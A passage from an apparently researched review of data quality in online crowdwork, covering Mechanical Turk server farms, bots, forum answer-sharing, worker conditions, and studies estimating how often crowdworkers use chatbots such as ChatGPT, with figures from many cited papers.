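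More than half of the server-farm workers contradicted themselves on a personality questionnaire about as much as a random clicker would. But they did well on short questions in simple English, and their guesses at the height of Mount Everest shifted when the researchers first mentioned a high or a low number, as people's guesses do. A program filling in boxes would be unlikely to produce these results. However, the sample consisted of workers who had answered an email invitation, which someone running bots might have ignored. The experiment shows that many suspected bots were people, but it does not rule out bots elsewhere on the platform.

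The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) reports that Litman and other colleagues later invited respondents whose answers looked automated to video interviews. In each case they describe, the respondent was a person. They also found online groups where people traded advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale.

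CloudResearch reports that it paid suspicious respondents to complete a survey during a live video call and saw rooms with 10 to 20 computers, where workers who spoke no English helped one another through the screening questions. In one survey, more people claimed to live in Thurmond, West Virginia, than the town has inhabitants. The video calls are much stronger evidence of collusion than a shared address. But the account comes from a company that sells protection against such groups, and the workers were helping one another qualify for a survey rather than labelling data.

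Other researchers counted far more bots. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, criticise their conclusion that only 14 of 529 Mechanical Turk participants were human. The researchers had included people who never finished the questionnaire and had treated a failed attention check as the mark of a bot. People fail attention checks too, particularly in a long, dull survey for low pay, so a failed check may justify excluding a response but doesn't show whether a person gave it.

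### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Amazon tightened its controls after 2018. The team that had found suspicious IP addresses behind 20% of responses in August 2018 found them behind about 10% in a smaller survey of 409 people in July 2020, and foreign addresses had almost disappeared. But when the researchers asked participants to type the date, 17% put the day before the month, which people raised in the United States rarely do. Some of them may have been immigrants, but others were probably foreign workers who had found better ways to keep their location out of the address records.

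The share of participants who claimed at least two unlikely things about themselves or their families, such as an artificial limb or gang membership, rose from 6% in 2018 to 21% in July 2020. The researchers attributed this to joke answers, which some participants admitted giving. But answering yes to everything, which CloudResearch regards as the signature of organised survey fraud, would produce the same pattern.

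The last results from Mechanical Turk before it closed were no better. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, covered 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms. An automated check for responses that no person had filled in flagged between 11 and 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform.

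Gordon and his co-authors did not think chatbots wrote the flagged responses. When they gave the survey to three AI systems, the systems scored higher than human participants on nearly every measure of quality. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions, like those of the simple scripts that people have used on surveys for decades. So Mechanical Turk did have bots by then, although the suspected bots of 2018 were mostly people.

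Prolific funded the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed in a trial and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, the true rate of false alarms could still be a little over 2%. False alarms could therefore account for all of the 1% on other platforms, but not for the 11 to 16% on Mechanical Turk. The trial used only five AI systems, and the detector may miss others. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who built an AI agent that can evade standard survey checks, objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool to them.

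A second team got higher figures when it gave participants on seven platforms tests designed to separate people from AI agents (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). Between 6% and 41% failed, depending on the platform. The Association for Psychological Science gives the figures as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Of the people the researchers tested in person, 2.4% also failed. If people online fail equally often and the tests catch every agent, agents made up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 38% of the Mechanical Turk sample. Both estimates are probably too high, because people who take surveys at home for money have more reason to rush than people sitting in front of a researcher, and rushing can make a person fail.

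The two studies rank the platforms in the same order but disagree on the amount of automation. For Prolific, one estimate is at most 1% and the other is perhaps 4%. Fully autonomous agents have certainly reached some surveys. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has detected such agents trying to complete them. Gordon and his co-authors found that differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or real participants' use of chatbots.

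Attention checks gave a misleading picture of those differences in the three-platform health survey. Only 11% of participants from Mechanical Turk failed them, compared with 20% on SurveyMonkey and 36% on Qualtrics. After removing these people, the researchers checked the remaining responses for other problems, such as a postcode in the wrong state, impossible body measurements and pasted text. Only 10.2% of the remaining Mechanical Turk responses passed all of these checks, compared with 70.5% on SurveyMonkey and 61.8% on Qualtrics. This is the pattern one would expect if many Mechanical Turk workers had learned to recognise attention checks.

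The 10.2% does not mean that nine in ten participants were frauds, because the researchers rejected a response for failing any one of up to 20 checks. Rejected responses from Mechanical Turk had failed only 1.6 checks on average. If each of 20 checks wrongly caught 1% of honest people, independently of the others, about 18% of honest people would fail at least one. SurveyMonkey also limited the number of questions, so the researchers had to drop the open questions there, which had exposed much of the bad work on other platforms. This may partly explain SurveyMonkey's lead over Qualtrics, but Mechanical Turk's deficit is too large to be explained by either the missing questions or honest people failing checks.

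A shared location is stronger evidence of misconduct when a worker has also pasted text, though alone it would be poor grounds for an accusation. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes three studies on Prolific between May and July 2025, with 928 participants. The researchers recorded keystrokes and identified about 9% who had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, most likely with a chatbot's help. These people were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant. The researchers suggest that some were hiding behind the same intermediary server.

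### What an address can identify

Network addresses were not designed to identify people, as Dennis and colleagues stress. Everyone in a household or student residence may share one. Coordinates are even less precise, because lookup services often assign the same point to many addresses across a city. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), which compared five sources of participants, found that unique addresses and locations were more common on Prolific and CloudResearch than on Mechanical Turk, on Qualtrics or among university students. Duplicate addresses among the students are unlikely to have come from server farms, since many students probably used the campus network.

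The opposite error, missing a worker who cheats, is harder to measure. Someone who runs three accounts through three home connections looks like three people. The researchers who audited their old surveys could see the true location of some foreign workers only because those workers had not masked it, and they guessed that some had forgotten to. A foreign worker who masked their location, wrote good English and knew the word "eggplant" would have passed as an ordinary American. Every rate in these studies is therefore based on suspicious traces, so it includes some honest people and leaves out the workers who evaded the checks most successfully.

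When researchers block suspicious addresses in advance, they can get some evidence of how many honest workers they wrongly exclude. The political scientists did this in October 2018, in a survey that 406 workers tried to enter. They turned away 85 and offered them a way to appeal. Nobody appealed, though one worker complained, saying they were an American travelling abroad. Honest workers might not bother to appeal over a few cents or dollars, but if most of the 85 had been wrongly excluded, more than one would probably have complained.

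### From surveys to labelling jobs

Nearly all the evidence on accounts comes from surveys, and the rates vary too much between sources of participants for a single figure to describe even surveys. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covers 13,053 people, documents wide differences in attentiveness and honesty between samples. Labelling jobs differ from surveys in ways that could make the rates higher or lower.

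The difficult part of cheating on a survey is qualifying for it. Participants have to live in the right country or have the right illness, but they answer only once, and few of the questions have correct answers. The most useful information to share is therefore how to answer the screening questions. US prosecutors alleged a scheme of this kind in indictments in 2025. According to the health survey paper, the organisers had paid people to pose as genuine respondents for market-research firms, using masked connections.

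A labeller may stay on a job for weeks and answer thousands of items, including test items that co-workers have already seen. This makes sharing answers more useful than in a survey, but it also leaves more evidence, because a platform can compare two accounts over hundreds of items that both answered, whereas Vuurens and colleagues had about seven. Labelling companies that interview or train their workers may keep out the hurried, unvetted people common on survey panels, but a worker who passes the interview can still let someone else use the account.

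In a labelling job with three votes per item, a worker with two accounts on the same item can decide the label alone. Duplicate accounts do less damage in a survey of 1,000 people, where a participant who enters twice adds one false response and barely moves the average.

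## What workers say in surveys, interviews and forums

Friends who share an internet connection can look like one person with several accounts. Akbar, a 19-year-old Mechanical Turk worker in Hyderabad, talked with his friends about jobs by phone and video, sometimes all night, but each used his own connection because they worried that the platform would suspend their accounts if they shared one.

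For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues interviewed 118 people in India between 2013 and 2015 and surveyed 1,364 workers in India and the United States on four platforms. They found that workers helped one another with accounts and payments, finding good jobs, and the tasks themselves.

Some of this help broke the rules. Joseph, a student in Kerala, could not open a Mechanical Turk account because his identity papers listed an old address. He bought one from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then worked through the account of a man he had met on Facebook, who cashed the cheques and kept 20% of the pay. Joseph was renting an account, but he did the work himself, so a requester still got one person's answers from one account.

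Help with the tasks themselves is harder to classify. Fareed, who depended on Mechanical Turk for his income, asked a neighbour how to tag images and check addresses in places he had never seen. Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple who worked on Microsoft's internal labelling platform, admitted a little sheepishly that they traded tasks, with Poonam taking the language ones and Sanjay the visual ones. This may well have improved their answers, but if the platform had sent both of them the same item, the two judgements it paid for would have come from one person.

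In the survey, about 10% of workers said they usually asked a forum, a friend or a relative when they did not understand the instructions. Gray and colleagues suggest separating jobs that allow teamwork from jobs that need independent answers, such as making training data for AI, and telling workers plainly which is which.

### How many workers are in contact

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who led this fieldwork and later wrote *Ghost Work* (2019), also helped map contacts between workers on Mechanical Turk. Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, paid workers $1 each to choose a nickname, swap it with workers they knew, and enter the nicknames they had received. Over about a month in 2015, 10,354 people took part, probably most of the active workforce. Only 1,389 (13.4%) had a link to anyone else. Half of those had one or two links, and one person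 had 321.

The true share was probably higher, because workers earned nothing extra for listing a contact. Forums also connect people who would never swap nicknames. About 59% of participants used at least one forum regularly, and about 90% of the reported links involved a forum.

The links covered only about one in 10,000 of all possible pairs of workers, so if a requester picked three workers at random for each item, they would almost never know one another. But workers choose their own jobs, and many follow the same forum posts. In an earlier test by Gray and colleagues, 4,856 workers did a simple 25-cent job, and 41% had found it through a forum. On days when more than 100 people did the job, the figure was 55%. Among the linked users of one Reddit forum, Yin and colleagues found that a worker had a link to about 5% of those who did the job on the same day, and to 0.5% of those who did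 it on other days. Workers who label the same item within hours of each other are therefore much more likely to be in contact than workers picked at random.

Workers who talk to each other are not necessarily colluding. Asked what they talked about, participants could choose jobs, requesters, software tools, daily life or other things, and most chose jobs. Yin and colleagues suggest that workers may also share answers, but the list had no separate option for this. Workers who were in contact with others had slightly higher approval ratings, averaging 98.6% compared with 97.4% for the rest. Advice about good requesters, greater experience or shared test answers could explain the difference.

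### What forums share and what they forbid

Much of the information that workers describe sharing is about requesters. In *Turkopticon* (2013), Irani and Silberman asked Mechanical Turk workers what they would put in a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Of the 67 who replied, 35 felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. The question invited complaints, and Irani and Silberman describe themselves as activists, so the 35 responses about rejection are better evidence of what angered workers than of how often unfair rejections happened.

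Irani and Silberman used the replies to design Turkopticon, a browser extension that shows workers' reviews of a requester next to that requester's jobs. Workers rate how well and how promptly a requester pays, how fairly they approve work, and how readily they answer messages. These ratings help honest workers avoid bad jobs without revealing any answers, but each review also includes a free-text comment, where a worker could reveal them.

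For *Being A Turker* (2014), Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues spent more than 200 hours reading Turker Nation, a forum used mainly by Americans. Members generally disapproved of cheating, and some admitted that a requester had been right to reject their work. But they had little sympathy for requesters who paid insultingly low rates and then attracted cheats. If a badly designed task was open to abuse, they considered that the requester's problem, though they offered to help fix the design.

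Another forum, MTurk Crowd, bans discussion of almost everything that appears in a survey after the public preview page. The forum's *Why can't we talk about survey content?* lists warnings about attention checks and hints about who qualifies among the forbidden topics. The forum argues that such talk distorts the results and that careful members will encourage requesters to post more surveys. Members may still say how long a survey took or that it seems broken, but they may not ask what to do in one, which blocks some honest requests for help. The rule covers surveys and does not mention test items in labelling jobs.

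Edlund, Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Crosstalk*, measured how much workers revealed in practice. They classified 4,338 comments about 278 studies, posted on Turkopticon and two forums during one week in January 2015. For 87 studies (31%), at least one comment appeared to give away something important, such as the hypothesis. For 142 studies, someone mentioned who qualified or which answers led to further paid work, although some of this may have been in the public description. These figures cover only studies that workers discussed.

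Edlund and colleagues then surveyed 253 Mechanical Turk workers. Most said they had seen important details of a study on a forum, and most said they had never posted any. Both can be true because thousands of people can read a single post. This also means that although only 8.5% of the comments were revealing, they could still reach many workers.

An earlier survey of 300 workers, published in 2013, suggested a smaller problem. Only about 13% had ever seen a discussion of a study's contents, and workers said they talked far more about pay and requesters' reputations. But only 28% of those surveyed read forums or blogs about Mechanical Turk, so growing forum use may explain part of the difference.

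The same researchers found evidence that workers can learn answers without anyone telling them. They gave 100 workers well-known trick questions and new ones built the same way. Workers who had completed more studies did somewhat better on the familiar questions but no better on the new ones. The researchers did not know which workers had seen the questions before, but repeated exposure is the most likely explanation. A labeller who sees the same test item on several jobs could learn the answer the same way.

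### Deceit or self-defence

The writer of one forum post recommended a $1.20 survey, mentioned that the qualifying questions asked whether the worker was Hispanic, and called it easy money for anyone who qualified. A requester cited the post as an example of how the forum helped workers cheat. He also complained that members shared answers to qualification tests, and said the forum had banned him when he objected. The labour researchers Martin and colleagues thought he had overreacted, since the writer had not told anyone to pretend to be Hispanic and may only have wanted to save others time.

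The post could save honest workers who were not Hispanic from an unpaid screening, but dishonest workers could also learn from it what to claim in the survey, even though the writer meant well.

Requesters have reason to suspect such claims. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study that asked for workers who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 people started it, and all but 33 dropped out when the researchers requested a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have had the reviews but not wanted to reveal their Yelp profile, though this is unlikely to be true of most of them.

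Labour researchers start with the requester's power over the worker. Irani and Silberman point out that Mechanical Turk's terms gave requesters the rights to all submitted work, including work they rejected and did not pay for. Requesters often judged work automatically, and Amazon did not require them to answer workers' complaints. One large requester, Dahn Tamir, explained that reading an email cost him more than he had paid for the task. The head of a crowdsourcing company said that when many workers complained about a check, his team would consider changing it but rarely reversed its decisions. A rejection caused by a wrong test item could therefore stand even after the requester found the mistake.

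Grading by majority vote gives honest workers a reason to share answers. Turker Nation members considered jobs graded this way risky, especially when the answers were matters of opinion. If 70% of careful, honest workers prefer the first of two chatbot responses, a requester who rejects minority answers would reject the work of the other 30%. Workers could avoid most of these rejections by finding out what others had chosen.

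In a more recent survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, US data workers who do AI training work reported a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. Most (87%) said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had enough training. The survey also found short time limits, unclear rules and unpaid suspensions. These conditions give workers reasons to look for help or shortcuts.

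Kenyan workers report similar problems at much lower pay. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) visited the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements. He reports that data labellers there often earn just a few dollars a day and that opaque algorithms largely manage their work.

This testimony is good evidence that many workers find their pay too low and the checks unfair, but much weaker evidence that these grievances cause cheating, because none of these studies compared the same workers under better and worse conditions. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues (2016) surveyed 848 Mechanical Turk workers, 84 people recruited on a university campus and 98 members of the Chicago public. The three groups reported problem behaviour,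 such as giving false answers or passing on information about a study, at similar rates, even though the Mechanical Turk workers earned about $6 an hour for taking part and the campus group about $12. The groups differed in many other ways, so pay may still have an effect, but the result suggests that low pay is not the whole explanation.

A copied label does the same damage whatever the worker's motive. The motive matters more when choosing a remedy, because a fair appeals process might reassure a frightened worker but would do little to stop someone who cheats for easy money.

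### What workers may not admit

Workers have good reason to keep quiet about breaking rules. In the survey by Edlund and colleagues, 81% had taken part in studies that asked them not to discuss the contents, and 88% said they respected such requests. Researchers, who are also requesters, ran the survey, so a worker might fear losing future work by admitting to a breach. Labellers who have signed non-disclosure agreements risk even more by describing how they pass a check.

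Necka and colleagues asked half of their participants about their own behaviour and the other half about the average participant's. They expected people to base their guesses about others on what they did themselves, but to feel less need to look good. The guesses could still be too high if people had heard a lot of gossip about cheating. The answer scale was also coarse. Its lowest option was "0–10%" of the time, so someone who never cheated and someone who cheated in one study out of twenty would have ticked the same box.

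The most active and the most aggrieved workers are probably overrepresented. Martin and colleagues could study only workers who posted, and Gray and colleagues found some of their interviewees through forums and other workers' referrals. Turkopticon's *For those studying Turkers (Journalists, researchers, etc.)* asks academics not to run experiments on forums, because forums depend on trust. It describes a study that simulated requesters with different ratings. Workers noticed it and could not tell it from a scam.

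Workers who honestly report having seen an answer may not have used it. A careful labeller may read a warning about a test item and give the same answer they would have given without it. To tell whether a worker used leaked answers, researchers would have to compare that person's accuracy on leaked and unleaked items, which these surveys did not include.

These surveys of Mechanical Turk workers also predate ChatGPT, so they contain no reports of language-model use. The reasons workers gave for asking friends would also apply to asking chatbots. Fareed needed help with unfamiliar places, and most of the US data workers lacked training for some tasks.

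It is also harder to survey workers about chatbots than about forums. Outlier and other platforms forbid outside help, so workers who admit to using a chatbot could lose their accounts, and the heaviest users might let the chatbot fill in the survey. The reported share of chatbot users is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

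## Studies that measure language-model use by workers

Few workers volunteer that they used a chatbot, so researchers estimate its use from the text workers submit, records of how they entered it, and what they admit when asked. All of these methods produce errors.

A text classifier is trained on examples written by people and examples written by a language model, and then estimates the probability that a model wrote a new text. It can wrongly flag people whose style resembles a chatbot's and miss model text that a worker has reworked. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested existing classifiers on answers to three real surveys. The classifiers easily detected simple chatbot use, but their performance fell towards chance when an AI system answered a whole survey in the character of one respondent.

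Survey pages can also record keystrokes and pasting. A worker who enters a 50-word answer with six keystrokes did not type it on the page, but may have written it in another program or pasted a passage from the task itself. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific had copied or pasted something. In their introduction, they counted up to 45% of submissions as evidently shaped by a language model. The journal version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, treats the copying and pasting only as suggestive of language-model use.

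In another method, researchers have a chatbot answer the survey questions in advance, then look for workers whose answers closely match its wording. A long, nearly identical answer is strong evidence that the worker used a chatbot, but the search misses chatbot-written answers that are worded differently.

Self-reports of AI use err in both directions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people at the end of a survey whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. All 150 participants on Prolific said no, although pasting records suggested that five had used it. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said yes. Most of those had also pasted suspicious text, but someone clicking at random could say yes without having used a chatbot.

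### The first measurement

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first measurement of language-model use by workers around 1 June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

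Ready-made classifiers for detecting AI-written text did poorly on this material. GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers produced with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It classified 99% of the test examples correctly, and 97% when tested on summaries of abstracts it had not seen in training.

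The estimate depends on the classifier's probability threshold. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) at least a 50% probability of coming from a model, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46% comes from these two results. Because the sample was small, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers checked the classifier against a log of keystrokes and pasting. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often passages from the abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, so most of the pasted text in them must have come from somewhere else. The classifier attributed ten of these thirteen to a model even at the stricter threshold. It attributed all five fully typed summaries to people, which is encouraging, but with only five summaries, a classifier that wrongly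 flagged 30% of human texts would still get them all right about one time in six.

Veselovsky and his co-authors chose the task partly because workers would be tempted to use a chatbot for it. Summarising a medical abstract is slow work for a person but easy for a language model, and workers could use the instructions as the prompt (according to the log, they often copied them). The researchers expected a summary to take about four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. A worker who finished in one minute with ChatGPT would earn $60 an hour. The researchers did not claim that their estimate would hold for other kinds of work.

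### An experiment in prevention

In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues moved the task to Prolific. Of 168 workers who received no instructions about AI, an estimated 33 to 35% used a language model. Three weeks later, the researchers randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups of about 80 to test ways of discouraging model use.

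The researchers made no request of some groups, asked some to summarise "in your own words", and explicitly told others not to use ChatGPT or other AI and warned that they would be monitored. In each case, a third of the workers saw the ordinary page, a third saw the abstract as an image so that they could not copy its text, and a third could not copy or paste anything. The table gives the classifier's estimate of model use in each group.

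| Request | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Explicit ban, with monitoring | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each figure could be off by several percentage points, so the averages are more informative than a comparison of any two neighbouring cells. On average, each obstacle lowered model use by about 7 points and the explicit ban lowered it by about 6. The hint about using one's own words lowered it by only 2, which could be chance. The ban and an obstacle together cut use by almost half. The same groups were both asked not to use a model and warned about monitoring, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

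The ban looked much more effective in workers' self-reports than in the classifier's estimates. On the ordinary page, the share of workers who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% without a request to 3.0% with the ban, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The ban probably did more to stop workers admitting to AI use than to stop them using it. Only 11 of the 31 workers who showed near-certain signs of AI use, such as an impossibly fast finish or formatting left over from ChatGPT's website, admitted using it.

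Disabling paste also has the side effect of removing some evidence of language-model use. Among workers who received no request, the share with near-certain signs of use fell from 10.9% to 1.2% when they could not paste, though the classifier's results changed little.

The summaries attributed to a model were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the key terms that the researchers had marked in the abstracts, compared with 31% for summaries attributed to people. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of how much wording two summaries of the same abstract share, compared with 27% for those attributed to people. Among summaries attributed to people, those written under the ban kept about 6% fewer key terms, which suggests that the ban lowered quality. It may have pushed some reluctant workers into writing their own summaries, which they did badly.

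Xu and Malkin tried both measures again in the summer of 2025, in a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. On Prolific, suspected model use fell from four people out of 50 to none when participants had to agree not to use AI, a difference too small to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling paste probably reduced model use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled and recording its use. Showing text as an image has also become much less effective since 2023, because common chatbots can now read images.

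### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later estimates range from 2% to more than 80%, and the choice of method alone can produce much of that spread. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, compared open-ended answers from four surveys run in 2021, before ChatGPT, with answers from three run in 2023 and 2024. They used language models to classify each answer as AI-generated or not. GPT-3.5, the most reliable of these models, flagged 31% of the later answers and 6% of the earlier ones, presumably all false positives. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the earlier answers, so its results are of little use.

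If GPT-3.5 had the same false-alarm rate after 2022 and missed nothing, the true share in the later surveys would be about 26%. But the false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 14% across the four early surveys, and that variation alone would put the estimate anywhere from 19% to 30%. The surveys also differed in topic and in where the participants came from. When the same researchers searched for answers that closely matched ones they had generated, they flagged only 2 to 3% of the later answers and under 0.5% of the earlier ones. This stricter search missed obvious cases, including a participant who had submitted a chatbot's offer to assist and its message that it had not been given a question, because that text did not resemble a generated answer to the question.

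Measured AI use also varies by platform. In Xu and Malkin's survey, pasting records and self-reports together flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk as AI users. The Mechanical Turk figure probably includes careless people who falsely said they had used AI, and two-fifths of the participants there came from closely related network addresses, so they may not have been independent. The keystroke study *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found that about 9% of Prolific participants submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them from doing so.

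The share of Prolific participants who report using language models varies with the question. In a survey by Janet Xu and colleagues, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third of participants said they had ever used one to help with open-ended questions, usually for help expressing their thoughts. Many who never had regarded it as cheating. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports that 73% of participants said they did not use AI in their work on Prolific, 6% said they used it to generate responses or choose multiple-choice answers, and the rest said they used it for small language corrections.

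Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen language-model use in their data. They relied most on two signs, an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Speed is a doubtful sign, because the suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than everyone else (a median of ten minutes, compared with six), though that difference could be due to chance.

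These studies mostly concern people who get help from a chatbot. Sean Westwood showed that language-model agents can now also pass ordinary attention checks by themselves, in work that the DC Sociological Society summarises in *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of the five people who wrote the reply works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

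### A direct count

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI use from workers' own ChatGPT histories instead of guessing from the submitted text. They obtained histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They used software to find chats that took place during a submission, and a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The model's classifications matched a human coder's 88% of the time on a sample of 100 submissions.

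Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over the three years. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but the 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, while the remaining workers averaged fewer than seven. The help was often limited, with 40% of assisted submissions involving a single exchange with ChatGPT.

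The 1% figure is compatible with an estimate of one third for summarising medical abstracts, because it covers everything people did on Prolific, including many studies where a chatbot would save little effort. Submissions that took longer or paid more were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which fits this explanation.

The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers regularly used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not see. It could also be too high, because the study excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT and presumably use it less for studies as well. Volunteers may also differ from other workers. Only 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their ChatGPT histories, and someone who used it constantly for paid work had a reason to decline. Donors who later withheld their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared them, which is some evidence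 that the missing records did not bias the estimate, but the people who never donated their histories could still have biased it.

The donated histories also suggest how much workers underreport their AI use. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and about 63% used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had received its help with a study at least once, the same share as in the donated histories, at least 43% of the whole sample should have reported using AI for a study.

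Embarrassment may not be the main reason for the gap. Other participants in the survey saw two lists of statements and reported only how many in each were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. The statement about AI help appeared in one list for about half of them and in the other list for the rest. Comparing each list's average count with and without that statement implied that 14% had used AI, which is not reliably higher than the 11% who said so directly. Workers may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT two years earlier, or may not think of it as help. The people who donated histories had completed an average of about 1,700 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once.

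Requesters approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the chats showed that the study had banned AI, and requesters paid all 60 workers.

### Multiple-choice answers

When a worker answers by clicking an option, a classifier has no text to examine. Prolific's optional detector for language-model help covers only open-ended questions. Opening another browser tab is weak evidence of language-model use, because people do so for many reasons. In Xu and Malkin's survey, it missed many suspected users and flagged many people who were not suspected.

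The best available evidence comes from the donated histories, in which Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions, or about one in 190 of all submissions, included help with a choice, rating or other answer from a fixed range. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT had supplied an attitude, preference, evaluation or something else specific to the person. So some workers ask a chatbot what to prefer, although the researchers could not see whether they submitted its answer.

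Some chatbot users seem to use the chatbot only for questions that require writing. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check whether participants had understood a paragraph. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected model users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. If most of the suspected users had asked a chatbot, more of them should have got it right. They probably picked an answer without reading the paragraph carefully, and an ordinary comprehension check can still catch that.

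None of these studies measures a long labelling job, where one person may answer thousands of similar items. Asking a chatbot about each photograph would take longer than glancing at it, but choosing between two long AI responses may take several minutes, so a chatbot could save the worker much more time on that task. The link between longer tasks and ChatGPT use also suggests that workers are more likely to use a chatbot to compare responses than to label simple images. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tries to detect model use from the labels alone.

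### When a model's help damages the data

For some labels, a requester might do better to ask a language model directly. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at classifying 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, political stance and similar features. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

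Accuracy here meant agreement with trained research assistants on texts that two of the assistants had labelled the same way. Pairs of Mechanical Turk workers chose the same label only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the assistants, so the crowdworkers may have been a weak comparison group. Still, the labels followed a detailed codebook, and a requester who only wants that codebook applied correctly doesn't particularly need a human to do it.

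Requesters often use crowdwork to find out what people think or do. The summarisation task came from a study of how information gets lost when people retell it, and an excellent summary by ChatGPT is useless for that purpose. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, make the same point about market research, where an AI agent can write fluently about a shampoo but "has never used it". One researcher surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues argued that if a model's output is good enough, there is no reason to pay a crowd for it.

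Answers written by language models can also shift a study's results. When Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11% of suspected model users wanted it deleted, compared with about 30% of the others. A company that relied on the flagged answers would underestimate how much its customers care about deletion.

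In experiments, the direction of the error depends on the task. In the keystroke study's simulations, undetected cheating by 9% of participants could shrink a measured effect by 10% and require up to 30% more participants. Sehgal and colleagues cite another projection in which a smaller share of assisted answers raised a survey estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

Help with language is easier to defend. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when they would accept model use. Of the 120 who answered, 14 said never, and about half would allow it in some cases, such as correcting grammar, finding facts or helping people writing in a second language. If a worker forms an opinion and has a chatbot fix the spelling, the requester still gets the worker's opinion. But a rule that allows only this kind of help is hard to enforce, because the finished text may look the same as text the chatbot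 wrote from scratch.

Even on items with correct answers, workers who use the same chatbot weaken redundancy, just as workers who share answers with each other do. If three workers copy the same model, the requester pays all three for that model's answer, including any mistakes.

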